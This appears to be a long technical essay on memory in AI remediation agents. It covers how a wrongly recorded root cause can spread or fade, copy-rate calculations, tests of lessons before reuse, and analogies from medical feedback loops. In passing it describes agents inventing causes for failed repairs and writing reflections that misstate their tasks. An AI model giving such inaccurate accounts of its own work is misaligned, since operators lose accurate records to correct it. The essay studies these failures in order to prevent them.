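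A model writing up the checkout incident would meet all three conditions: it is told to explain what went wrong, no list of possible causes is complete, and a full connection pool resembles a textbook fault. Unlike the game, the incident involved a real failure, so it is reasonable to ask for a cause, but the model may give one even if the evidence doesn't identify it.

Neutral wording is not enough if the process only adds entries. Wang and colleagues also ran a loop that accepted any safeguard that did no measurable harm and never removed one. Even with a neutral instruction, the useless safeguard had entered 11 of 60 runs after four rounds. It changed nothing, so it could not lower any score. A different rule accepted a safeguard only if the model cited a failure that the program confirmed and the safeguard stopped. This rule admitted all of the useful safeguards and none of the useless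 ones. Operators have no program that can confirm a root cause like this, but they can at least require each entry to cite a query result that exists.

Another option is to let the model write nothing. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an instruction that makes the model decide whether to store a rule before it drafts anything. To store one, the model must point to an identifiable decision and an observed result that links it to progress or an avoided error. A bare score or an unexplained failure doesn't qualify. This would stop a model from inventing a reason for a failed repair. The model would probably still store the checkout entry, because the agent restarted the proxy and latency fell. For remediation, the instruction would have to rule out links based only on one event following another.

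### Letting a program report what happened

A model can also get the facts of a run wrong before drawing any conclusion from them. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied old logs from Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In 16 of the 50 tasks that produced reflections, at least half of the later reflections nearly duplicated earlier ones. Those 16 tasks produced 121 reflections, none of which mentioned the task's object. When the task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, all 14 reflections referred to a tomato and a microwave, although the agent received the correct task before every attempt.

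False notes don't always cause the failures that follow them. Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with the memory wiped before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first try. With the memory, those two had taken seven and eight tries, so the notes had done harm there. The agent did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, even without the notes. The logs also came from an already old model, gpt-3.5-turbo. Its successor, gpt-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but also solved only two of the tasks.

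Dixit and colleagues then had a program extract the failed and repeated actions from each run and list them for the model. The share of reflections that mentioned the right object rose from zero to 86 percent, and the agent solved three tasks. The new prompt also repeated the task description above the list, which would help the model name the object even without the list. Even so, splitting the work this way suits remediation. A program can copy timestamps, query results and error messages straight from the tool calls, so errors in the model's recall can't alter them. The model is still needed to suggest a cause, because a program can't copy that from a log.

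The detail of the feedback may matter as well. On programming tasks, where a failed test shows exactly which check failed, reflections became stuck in 17 percent of cases. On three kinds of task where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, the rate ranged from 32 to 82 percent. The tasks differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but "latency returned to normal" is the less detailed kind of feedback.

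### What repeated rewriting loses

Some agents merge new incidents into old entries, as Azure's does when it combines past conversations into operational insights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of rewriting under favourable conditions in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without a memory and gave the model the correct solutions one at a time, having it update its stored lessons after each one. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 52.6 percent of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

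Every solution was correct, so the errors must have entered during the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues report that the model merged lessons from tasks that only looked alike, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted its lessons too closely to the examples it had seen. In ALFWorld, for instance, lessons interfered between two chores that differ mainly in whether the object must be cleaned before it is put away. An operations agent might start with the lesson "if the pool is full of idle connections, restart the proxy" and, after several merges, end up with "if checkout is slow, restart the proxy".

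Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the update caused the damage by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see or change while it processed the same stream of puzzles.

| What the model does with each new solution | Later accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds or deletes lessons, but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
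| Keeps the raw solutions and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

The gap between 50 and 70 percent is the most relevant to entrenchment. The model only added lessons in both cases, but it could see the earlier ones in just one of them. Seeing them apparently changed how it interpreted new evidence. A remediation agent that reads "restart the proxy" before writing up the next slowdown could repeat the error in its write-up, even if the earlier lesson didn't bias its investigation.

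Newer models showed the same rise and fall when they managed their own memory, but the decline didn't always erase the gain. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 40 percent of puzzles without memory, 58 percent at its peak and 48 percent after 400 steps. GPT-5.5 went from 78 to 80 and then to 68 percent.

The order of incidents also affects what an agent learns. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) repeated and shuffled the tasks given to two memory methods. In shuffled order, performance fell by 4.5 percent instead of rising by the expected 1.5 percent. Outages don't arrive in a helpful order, so two identical agents might learn different things from the same incidents if they encountered them in different orders.

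*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* gives reason for caution about keeping raw episodes and writing no lessons, which these results seem to favour. It tested raw histories on a stream of 200 injected incidents. Without a memory, the agent diagnosed and repaired 62.7 percent of them. When it retrieved past incidents by similarity, the figure fell to 59.4 percent, because incidents with matching symptoms often had different causes. When the model chose which histories to read, it fell to 31.8 percent. The agent tended to pursue the hypothesis of the first history that looked relevant, even after later evidence supported a different one. Written playbooks, which say how to recognise a fault and repair it, did best at 65.4 percent, but that is only about five more incidents than with no memory.

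The two sets of results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues' agent had the correct solutions in view when it faced closely related puzzles, while the operations agent had to pick the right history from a growing collection. An agent should keep its raw episodes, because they are the only way to check or rebuild a lesson, but it need not read them at the start of every investigation.

### Testing a lesson before the agent uses it

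Before saving a playbook, the Self-Defining Operator checks only that the detector, a small program that recognises the symptoms, compiles and that the playbook it refers to exists. During a later incident, the agent also checks the playbook's stated condition before acting. This check protects well against a wrong match if the condition is the fault itself, such as a missing configuration file. It would do little for checkout if the condition were "all connections are in use", because that is true whichever explanation is right.

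Huang and colleagues built a more demanding test into OpsHarness, a layer of stored knowledge and tools around a general coding agent. After a diagnosis, a user marks it as right or wrong and supplies the actual root cause. OpsHarness then compares the correct runs with the wrong ones. Steps that recur in correct runs become candidates for reuse. In a wrong run, the system looks for the first step that conflicts with the confirmed cause and proposes a correction, using a correct run on a similar incident if there is one. Each edit adds, changes or deletes a single item, such as a rule or a diagnostic step.

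A proposal is a small set of these edits, and it must pass two tests in a copy of the system. In the first test, the agent again diagnoses the incidents that led to the proposal. Accuracy must not fall, token use must not rise by more than about 5 percent, and at least one of the two must improve. In the second, the agent diagnoses other past incidents, chosen to cover different fault types and periods, and must do no worse than before. A proposal that fails goes back for up to three rounds of revision.

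Huang and colleagues tested the gates by running four models through two public benchmarks in sequence. The gates rejected 37 percent of proposals. In the last of 12 stages, the full system diagnosed 83 percent of incidents correctly, compared with 43 percent for a version that learned nothing. A version that skipped the full check and kept any proposal that helped with the incidents it came from diagnosed only 33 percent correctly. In one case, repeated network failures led this version to give network anomalies more weight. The change helped with those incidents but then caused it to misdiagnose processor and memory faults that it had previously got right.

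This is the strongest evidence in the section for testing lessons before use, and it also shows that unchecked learning can be worse than none. But both gates measure agreement with labels, which in production come from engineers rather than from a benchmark's answer key. If engineers have repeatedly confirmed the wrong cause, a rule that reproduces their mistake will pass. In the June 15 incident, feedback given during the first half hour would have marked the mistaken database diagnosis as correct.

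The first gate could even favour such a rule, since it accepts an edit that makes diagnosis less work without changing accuracy, and going straight to the usual cause takes little work. Whether the second gate rejects the rule depends on whether the other incidents include one where the usual cause was not responsible and somebody recorded that correctly.

In production, OpsHarness can act on very little evidence. In one case, an alert fired at 12:07 and the system listed three possible causes. An engineer rejected the first two and confirmed the third, a database synchronisation fault. By 13:00, OpsHarness had begun turning that one diagnosis into stored knowledge. When the same failure returned the next day, it put the synchronisation fault first and finished in under two minutes. This is how the system should work if the engineer was right, but a mistaken confirmation would have led to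 an equally quick diagnosis the next day.

### A record for the checkout incident

A better record of the checkout incident would separate what the agent saw from what it inferred. The version below uses invented times and quantities, and the 39 percent comes from the earlier calculation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | 14:02, latency alert on checkout. All 50 proxy connections in use, requests waiting. Not saved: what each connection was doing, which queries the database was running. |
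| Action | 14:09, restarted the proxy. The agent changed nothing else. |
| Outcome | 14:12, latency normal. No new alert by 14:42. No untreated copy of the proxy to compare. |
| Suspected cause | The proxy fails to release connections. Belief 39%, up from 30% before the restart. |
| Rivals not excluded | Slow queries from other work on the database; a burst of traffic; a build-up of retries that the restart cleared; something not listed. |
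| Conditions of validity | The restart is a mitigation only. The suspected cause applies only if many connections are idle while the pool is full. Check this before reusing it, and again after any change to the proxy. |

A program should fill in the first three fields, with links to the original query results, and nobody should edit them afterwards. The last three are judgements that later evidence may change. *WorldLines* (2026) separates a household robot's memory in a similar way. The robot's list of events only grows, while its beliefs about the world carry a source and a time and can become stale or contradicted. *STAIR* (2026), a system for responding to security incidents, stores each action with the state before it, the feedback and the validated effect. For checkout, the validated effect would be that latency fell, and the record would need a separate field for the cause.

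The entry under "Observation" about what the agent didn't save is easy to leave out, but it may be the most useful part. Whoever investigates next can learn from it which evidence would settle the question, and it keeps readers from assuming that somebody examined the database and found nothing.

The field for rival explanations addresses a problem that *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with an example. An agent whose requests to an outside service keep timing out stores "API X failed" and stops using the service, so it never finds out that the timeouts came from a temporary limit on requests. The paper's system stores both explanations, each with a probability, and shows them to the agent. It had the best average results among the methods compared on ALFWorld and on a test of memory for long conversations.

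Keeping probabilities doesn't by itself prevent overconfidence. Liao and colleagues update a supported explanation with this formula:

new belief = 1 − (1 − old belief) × (1 − strength of the new evidence)

If the checkout agent starts with 30 percent confidence and gives each recovery a strength of 0.3, its confidence rises to 51, 66 and then 76 percent over three recoveries. That is too high if the report job caused all three slowdowns. The designer has to give less strength to evidence that would also be expected under a rival explanation, and less again when that evidence repeats.

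The record still supports a useful lesson: "When checkout's connection pool is full, save the state of each connection and list the database's running queries, then restart the proxy if service can't wait." This advice is correct whether the proxy, the report job or something else caused the pool to fill.

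## Estimating whether a wrong entry will fade or spread

Even a careful agent will sometimes record the wrong cause. Whether that error fades or spreads depends on how strongly the records an agent reads affect the ones it writes. If the checkout agent mostly judges each slowdown afresh, correct diagnoses may gradually outnumber an early mistake about the proxy, but if it mostly repeats what it retrieves, it can copy the mistake into many new records. An operator can measure this influence and use it to estimate which outcome is more likely.

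### Agents tend to repeat what they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides early evidence. It tested three agents, none of them for remediation, mostly on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one predicted the path a car should take, and one identified attacks in network traffic. Before each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks as examples. The table shows how often the agents succeeded under four rules for adding to memory.

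| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

For the first two agents, storing everything was worse than learning nothing. The strictest rule, which stood in for a human reviewer, did best throughout.

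Xiong and colleagues also found that when a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, which they call experience-following. This correlation alone doesn't prove imitation, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. A second comparison is more convincing. The driving agent retrieved the same examples, but with the correct path in place of the one it had predicted. It did better at once, so errors in the stored outputs had been causing new errors. The gap between the two versions widened during the run when the agent stored everything or relied on the language model's judgement, but closed under the strict rule.

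Deleting records helped only when the agent had a reliable way to judge them. One rule removed a record if the agent had retrieved it several times and had done poorly, on average, in those tasks. This raised success on network attacks from 63.3 to 67.7 percent when known answers were used to judge the agent's performance, but lowered it from 60.7 to 53.1 percent when the language model judged it. Many of the records removed using known answers were ones the agent had retrieved for similar tasks but hadn't followed, so the gain came partly from clearing out unhelpful examples. A simpler rule, which deleted records that the agent rarely retrieved, shrank the memories by 60 to 85 percent and lowered success by less than two points.

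For a remediation agent, the signal "service recovered" is more like the language model's judgement than a known answer, because a repair can succeed even when the diagnosis is wrong, as often happened on SREGym.

There is some evidence that models also copy from examples when diagnosing incidents. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a correct diagnosis of one banking-system incident as an example while it diagnosed another. The benefit depended largely on whether the two incidents had the same faulty component, which suggests that the model copied the component's name more than it followed the diagnostic method.

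How strongly agents copy from memory varies widely. When *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) replaced correct memories with distorted ones, failures rose by 84 to 93 percentage points across three models. The questions depended on those memories, so the models had little other information to use. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) found that agents often fail to follow condensed experience, such as summaries and rules, even when they benefit from memory overall. An operator therefore can't apply a published copying rate to a new agent.

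### Two ways of copying, with invented numbers

How the agent copies from its records matters as much as how often it does so. In this illustration, a record is false if it names the wrong cause, and f is the fraction of the agent's records for one kind of incident that are false. A fresh diagnosis is wrong 30 percent of the time. After each incident, the agent adds one record and removes none.

Suppose first that the agent copies the cause from one random record 90 percent of the time and diagnoses afresh otherwise. The chance that its new record is false is:

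0.9f + 0.1 × 0.30

If half the records are false, this comes to 48 percent, so the false share drifts down. It comes to 12 percent if a tenth are false, so the share drifts up. For any copying probability below 1, the share stops drifting only at 30 percent, the error rate of a fresh diagnosis.

Copying still slows the correction. If the agent never copies, the store has to double to halve the gap between the false share and 30 percent. With 50 percent copying it has to grow fourfold, and with 90 percent copying about a thousandfold. If a store began with several mistakes, its false share could stay well above 30 percent for the life of the product.

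Now suppose that the agent reads three random records and, 90 percent of the time, adopts the verdict that most of them support. At least two of three are false with probability 3f² − 2f³, so the chance of a new false record becomes:

0.9(3f² − 2f³) + 0.03

This equals f at three points, near 3, 56 and 91 percent. Below the tipping point of 56 percent, the false share falls toward 3 percent, and above it the share rises toward 91 percent. An agent with this habit can end up making far fewer errors than it would without a memory, because the majority of three independent diagnoses is right 78 percent of the time when each is right 70 percent of the time. It can also become entrenched and make three times as many errors as it would without a memory.

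Whether a wrong entry fades or spreads depends on the early entries. If the first three records are all fresh diagnoses, there is a 22 percent chance that at least two are false, and in most stores that start this way the false share will move toward 91 percent. The average false share over many such agents would be roughly 22 percent, which is better than 30 percent, but hardly any single agent would be near that average.

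The two agents differ only when the retrieved records disagree:

| False records among the three retrieved | Random copier writes a false record | Majority follower writes a false record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 33% | 3% |
| 2 | 63% | 93% |
| 3 | 93% | 93% |
| Where the false share settles | 30% | About 3% or 91% |

An operator who tested an agent only with entirely correct or entirely false memories couldn't tell these two apart.

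The favourable outcome also depends on errors being independent, but the checkout agent's errors are linked because the same report job misleads it every time. If fresh diagnoses of that slowdown are wrong 70 percent of the time, the stable points move to 9 and 97 percent and the tipping point to 44 percent. A store filled with fresh diagnoses would then start above the tipping point and get worse. An overall error rate of 30 percent can include symptoms with much higher rates, like this one, so the calculation should be done separately for each kind of incident.

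### Stores that end mostly true or mostly false

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this kind with real language models. Each run concerned one invented fact, such as a figure for a fictional company. The store began with ten records, and in the main runs nine gave a version of the figure with one digit changed. At each of 150 steps, the program drew eight records at random, asked the model for the figure and added its answer to the store. The program did not warn the model that records might be wrong, and it never removed any.

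The experiment measures what the paper calls the copy function, γ(φ). Here φ is the share of retrieved records that are false, and γ(φ) is the probability that the model then writes a false answer. The two percentage columns in the table above are copy functions for imaginary agents. Averaging γ(φ) over all the draws that a store with false share f could produce gives γ_eff(f), the chance that the next record is false. With n records in the store, the expected change in f at each step is:

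(γ_eff(f) − f) / n

The paper also gives a threshold of 1/k for the copy rate, where k is the number of records retrieved. When the share of false records, f, is small, a draw of k records includes a false one with a probability of about kf. If the model repeats that lone false record more than 1/k of the time, the false share among new records exceeds f, so the overall false share grows. With eight records, the threshold is 12.5 percent. In a later test with real facts, comparing the measured copy rate with the threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs.

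Most runs ended near one extreme or the other. In 220 runs with five open-weight models, 173 stores ended mostly false, 39 ended at most 31 percent false, and only 8 landed in between. The average false share was 79 percent, but only 18 runs finished within ten percentage points of that average.

Two runs with the model Gemma 3 27B show how early outcomes can diverge. In both, seven of the eight records in the first draw were false. In one run, the model still answered correctly and went on to write 148 true records out of 150. In the other, it repeated the false figure and never wrote a true record. The runs used different invented facts, so chance may not fully explain the different outcomes.

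Larger models did no better. Chen and colleagues predicted that, with two frontier models, fewer than half of the stores would end up with mostly false entries, but 85 percent of the 40 runs did. This happened in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 of 20 with GPT-4o. Nobody has published the same test on the newer models that have since replaced them.

The formula explains only part of this. For four of the five open-weight models, it predicted that a store starting with 90 percent false entries would improve on average, yet most of those stores remained mainly false. Chen and colleagues offer no mechanism for the discrepancy and could not locate a tipping point. The 56 percent figure in the invented example is exact only because it follows from a made-up copying rule.

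Whether a wrong entry fades or spreads may depend partly on its topic. In one version of the experiment with nine topics, all five models ended with mostly false stores on the same four topics and mostly true stores on the other five. A copy rate averaged over topics could therefore hide topics on which models nearly always repeat the false record. This is another reason for an operator to measure the rate separately for each kind of incident.

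### How closely a remediation agent resembles the experiment

The models had no independent evidence about a fictional company, whereas a remediation agent can query its telemetry. Chen and colleagues came closer to that situation by testing the models on 36 real capital cities. When every retrieved record named the wrong capital, the models repeated it 71 percent of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41 percent for those they knew best, compared with 100 percent for invented facts. Telemetry should similarly reduce copying if it contradicts the stored cause, but during the checkout slowdown it appears to support that cause because the connection pool is full.

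Starting with a smaller share of false records didn't prevent the problem, which matters because few operators would start with a memory that is 90 percent false. With Gemma, a store that began 10 percent false ended mostly false in 10 of 20 runs. This happened in 70 percent of runs when the store began 30 percent false, 75 percent when it began 50 percent false, and 68 percent when it began 90 percent false.

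The retrieval method made more difference. The main experiment drew records at random, while most deployed agents search by similarity. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with an embedding search on two models and ten topics. The share of runs ending mostly false fell from 53 to 3 percent for stores that began 10 percent false, but rose from 93 to 100 percent for stores that began 90 percent false. Because the question never changed, the search kept returning the same eight records, and the model kept reading whichever version ranked highest at the start.

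A remediation agent's searches vary more, because no two incidents produce identical symptoms. But a recurring alert with nearly the same wording each time is close to the frozen case, so the first few records could determine every later diagnosis of that alert, whether those records are right or wrong.

### Early corrections and three other remedies

Chen and colleagues tested four remedies against success criteria they had set in advance. The first replaced 15 of the model's 150 answers with verified true records, either at the start, at even intervals, or at the end. The share of stores that ended mostly false was 20 percent with early corrections, 33 percent with evenly spaced ones, 40 percent with late ones and 47 percent with none. Each rate comes from only 15 runs, but the order was the same in a larger test with 220 runs per schedule.

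Dilution explains the order. Adding 15 true records to a store of 10 multiplies the false share by 10/25, or 0.4, while adding them to a store of 145 multiplies it by 145/160, or about 0.91. In the invented example, the majority follower needs 7 correct records to fall below the tipping point if 9 of its 10 records are false, but 64 if 91 of its 100 are false. Reviewing an agent's first diagnoses of a new kind of alert is therefore much more useful than reviewing the same number a year later.

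The second remedy was a consistency gate, which admitted a new answer only if it agreed with most of the retrieved records. The gate helped or did no harm when the store started mostly true. When the store started mostly false, it rejected corrections and admitted the falsehood. In one comparison, three models' stores ended 73, 75 and 93 percent false without the gate, and all three ended above 99 percent false with it. An agent applies much the same gate when it counts agreement with its stored patterns as confirmation of a new diagnosis.

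The third remedy, labelling each record with its source, lowered the share of stores that were mostly false in only two of five models. It reduced copying sharply in some models (from 80 to 22 percent in one) but increased it in others (from 31 to 58 percent in one). Labels changed outcomes only when they correlated with the truth. The label "written by the agent" doesn't help a reader much if the agent wrote nearly everything. "Engineer confirmed against the database's query log" would be more useful, provided that engineers' confirmations are usually right.

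The last remedy replaced one retrieved record with the model's own previous answer. For stores that started mostly false, it made one model's results worse and left the other four about the same.

### Memories that replace their entries

Chen and colleagues' results apply to append-only stores, which never remove a record. Many agents also overwrite or merge entries. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, analyse a memory that keeps at most four experiences per task, such as the most efficient success and the latest failure, and replaces them as better or newer ones arrive. If each update turns a correct entry wrong with probability at most a, and a wrong entry correct with probability at least b, the long-run share of wrong entries is at most:

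a / (a + b)

The paper writes a as γ, which is unrelated to the copy function. If 2 percent of correct entries go wrong at each update and 8 percent of wrong ones get corrected, at most a fifth will be wrong in the long run. If only 0.5 percent of wrong entries get corrected, at most four fifths will be wrong.

Unlike the two-peaked result, this one gives a single limit whatever the store contained at first. That is less reassuring than it looks, because the result assumes that the two rates don't depend on how many entries are already wrong, and in an agent that copies they do. The majority follower has the same stable points and the same tipping point whether it appends records or overwrites random ones. In a store of fixed size, an unlikely run of good diagnoses could eventually carry it back across the tipping point, but this would take longer in a larger store.

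Replacing old records mainly affects the speed of correction. Suppose a majority follower has 100 records, 91 of them false, and from now on one new record in five is a verified correct one. If each new record overwrites a random old one, the false share falls to the tipping point after about 285 incidents. If the store only grows, it takes about 1,600. An engineer doing a single clean-up would have to overwrite 36 false records with correct ones or delete 80 false ones. Deletion takes more work because it adds no true records. It may also not last, because an agent can derive a deleted error again from the records that error influenced (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026, *More Memory, Worse Agents*).

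Yang and colleagues tested replacement by making 10 percent of the first round's entries noisy. After ten rounds, noisy entries made up 0.15 percent of the four-slot memory and 1.02 percent of a comparison memory that kept adding experiences. Dilution alone could explain the second figure, because 10 percent falls to 1 percent if every round adds as many entries as the first. The researchers counted only the noise they had planted, so the test doesn't show how many new errors the agents wrote.

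Overwriting can also destroy correct records. Zhang and colleagues saw lessons get worse with repeated rewriting, even when every solution behind them was correct. An append-only store keeps correct entries available even when false ones outnumber them. Chen and colleagues built stores that were 90 percent false and found that models gave the right answer in only 13 to 23 percent of single attempts. Over eight attempts with different random draws, the models gave the right answer at least once for 63 to 75 percent of questions.

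In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, the agent edits its playbooks and detectors as files in the application's code repository. With version control, the agent can revise what it reads after new incidents, and people can still check earlier versions to see what an edit removed.

### What an operator can measure

The operator should first measure the error rate of a fresh diagnosis with a memory-off comparison, in which the agent diagnoses some incidents without access to its memory. These can be past incidents if their telemetry still exists and their causes are known from stronger evidence than a recovery. The operator should group them by symptom because, as the checkout example shows, an agent with a tolerable overall error rate can still usually misdiagnose one symptom.

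The copy function takes more work. The operator replays the same incidents and controls what the agent retrieves. If it normally reads three records, some replays should include no false ones and others one, two or three. The false records should be plausible, like the entry about the proxy. Writing γ₀ to γ₃ for the share of wrong diagnoses in each case, the chance that the next record will be false is:

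γ₀(1 − f)³ + 3γ₁f(1 − f)² + 3γ₂f²(1 − f) + γ₃f³

If the result is higher than the current false share f, the memory is getting worse. Suppose the replays give 10, 25, 60 and 85 percent. The formula then equals f at only one value, about 24 percent, so this agent has no tipping point, and its memory would recover slowly from a bad start. If its error rate without memory is 30 percent, the memory is a modest improvement.

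These estimates need varied incidents. When Chen and colleagues measured the copy function on three topics, their predictions for 44 new topics were off by an average of 28 percentage points, always too optimistic. When they measured it on 22 topics and predicted the other 22, the error fell to 7 or 8 points. Several of the copy rates measured on three topics rested on fewer than 30 observations, and some on none. Thirty replays for each number of false records would be enough to distinguish the random copier from the majority follower, but not to locate a tipping point precisely.

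The calculation also needs the current share of false entries, which the operator can estimate by checking a random sample against the original evidence. Correct answers from the agent can't replace this check, because a false entry may not affect them. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced errors through long conversations and found that some remained in memory without showing in the model's responses. The operator also needs to know how much the records retrieved for successive incidents of the same kind overlap, which can be measured from the retrieval logs. If the same few records come back nearly every time, the formula's assumption of random draws fails, and checking those records is more useful than calculating an average.

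Finally, the operator should count the verified corrections entering the memory and the records of the same kind already there when they arrive. Ten corrections a month may be plenty for an alert with 15 records but make almost no difference to one with 2,000.

Resolution speed and an entry's success rate are easier to collect, but both can mislead. The Self-Defining Operator's memory cut resolution time for recurring faults by 52 percent, which is valuable, but an agent that goes straight to the wrong cause is also fast, and if the service recovers by itself, the record will show a quick success. An entry's success rate is how often the outcome was good after the agent retrieved it. Yang and colleagues show that this rate can be high for an entry that contributes nothing, and that more data makes it more precise without removing the bias. For example, if the checkout slowdown always ends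 when the report job does, the restart entry will have a perfect record even if the restart does nothing. An entry's contribution is the difference between the success rates with and without it, and the rate without it is unknown unless the agent sometimes handles the same kind of incident with the entry withheld.

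## Keeping evidence that could prove the memory wrong: lessons from medicine, policing and aircraft maintenance

The checkout agent's stored entry lists the proxy as the cause, so the agent checks the proxy first in each new slowdown. It finds a full connection pool, restarts the proxy, sees latency fall and writes another record. The agent never queried the database, so none of these records mentions it. An engineer who later searches them for evidence against the proxy explanation will find none, and could easily take that absence as support for the explanation.

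Researchers in medicine and policing have studied the same problem in models whose use affects the records they later learn from. Aircraft maintenance has a way to check for wrong diagnoses, but a restart usually destroys the evidence that such a check needs.

### How a remembered cause decides what the agent looks at

A memory is meant to let the assistant skip work, and this is often harmless. The note "ruled out Kafka partition imbalance", from Observe, saves time if the same incident is still going on. Kafka passes messages between services, and an imbalance overloads some of its queues. A month later the queues may be unbalanced, and the assistant would still skip checking them because of the note. A wrong root cause is easier to detect than a note like this because it leads to a fix that may fail.

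*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, keeps an archive of past investigations. Its agent queries this archive first in each new session, so that the next identical alarm "starts where the last one left off". The team has safeguards, including a link from every claim to the query behind it. In one case, an alarm looked like a capacity shortage across a whole model. The agent matched each error to its routing record and found that 96.5 percent came from two groups of servers, which led it to a bug in another system. If the agent had recalled a capacity shortage and stopped there, it would have had no reason to match those records.

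The order in which an agent runs its checks can by itself determine which cause it records. In an invented version of the checkout problem, the report job causes 70 percent of slowdowns and a defective proxy causes 30 percent. The agent has two checks and stops at the first positive result. The proxy check mostly looks at whether the pool is full. It is positive in 95 percent of incidents caused by a defective proxy, but also in 80 percent of those caused by the job. The database check lists the running queries. It is positive in 95 percent of incidents caused by the job and 5 percent of the others.

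| | Proxy | Report job | No cause found |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cause | 30% | 70% | |
| Recorded cause, proxy check first | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| Recorded cause, database check first | 30% | 68% | 2% |

The last two rows have the same incidents and checks, so a memory that puts the proxy first produces evidence for itself, even if the agent reads every result without bias. If the agent ran both checks each time, both would be positive in 55 percent of incidents, and it would learn that at least one of them can't distinguish the two causes.

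Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, studied early stopping in agents without memory. They gave six open-weight models the alerts from 300 faults in two applications and had GPT-5 check 3,073 of the resulting investigations for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Four were associated with the largest drops in accuracy: settling too early on one hypothesis, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief that later evidence contradicted. When any of the four was present, the models were at least 15 percentage points less likely to identify the cause.

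These are correlations, and a hard fault could cause both a hasty hypothesis and a wrong answer. The models were also weak by current standards. On the easier application, the best model's three guesses included the right component and fault type only 36 percent of the time. An agent that recalls a past cause has a hypothesis before it sees any telemetry, so it would probably settle early more often, but the study didn't test that.

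### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send asthmatic patients home, they would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

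Testing the models on more patients from the same records couldn't expose the problem, because those patients had received the same kind of care. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read, and the researchers assumed that these had learned the rule too. They knew how to correct for asthma but didn't know which other patterns needed correcting, so they chose a simpler model whose weights they could inspect. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer readable model on 9,847 of the patients, it learned the asthma rule again. It also assigned a lower risk to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that early and aggressive care explains those results too.

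A remediation agent could make the same mistake when it ranks alerts by urgency. If engineers respond to every payment alert within a minute, the records will show short payment incidents that did little damage, and an agent that ranks alerts by past damage will rank payment alerts lower. Each record therefore needs to include how quickly people responded and what they did, as well as how the incident ended.

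The pneumonia case had no feedback loop, because doctors had shaped the data and no model had yet influenced the doctors. The misleading rule was also easy to spot, since any doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. An agent's memory is at least as readable as those rules. Reading it will catch entries that look strange, but not the one that blames a slow checkout on a full connection pool, because that explanation is sensible.

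### Models retrained on the results of their own advice

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated the loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using the records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients. A model predicts which patients will die. If doctors trust a wrong prediction of death, they may replace treatment with pain relief, and the patient dies. The record then shows the prediction as correct, and the model learns from it at the next update. In the simulation, every wrong prediction of death that a doctor trusted became a recorded death, which Adam and colleagues describe as a worst case.

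The models at first wrongly flagged about 20 percent of the patients who would survive. When doctors trusted every prediction, that share kept rising as the models were updated. For one type of model, the usual measure of accuracy, AUC, hardly changed. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, and the ranking stayed much the same while more survivors scored above the cut-off for being flagged. In another comparison, a model trained on two years of data and never updated did better than one that kept learning from the corrupted records, although updating helped when the records were clean.

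Sceptical doctors slowed the process considerably. Leaving suspect records out of the updates also helped. The best rule discarded every new record in which the model had predicted death. It did almost as well as an ideal rule that removed only the false deaths, though on this dataset it improved accuracy even without a feedback loop. Discarding the model's least confident predictions did worse than discarding recorded deaths at random. An agent's confidence may be an equally poor guide to which of its records are wrong.

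Under an equivalent rule, the checkout agent would learn nothing about the proxy from incidents in which it had already blamed the proxy. This is sound in principle, but if the agent blames the proxy nearly every time, it will have almost no evidence to learn from unless it investigates some incidents without the memory entry.

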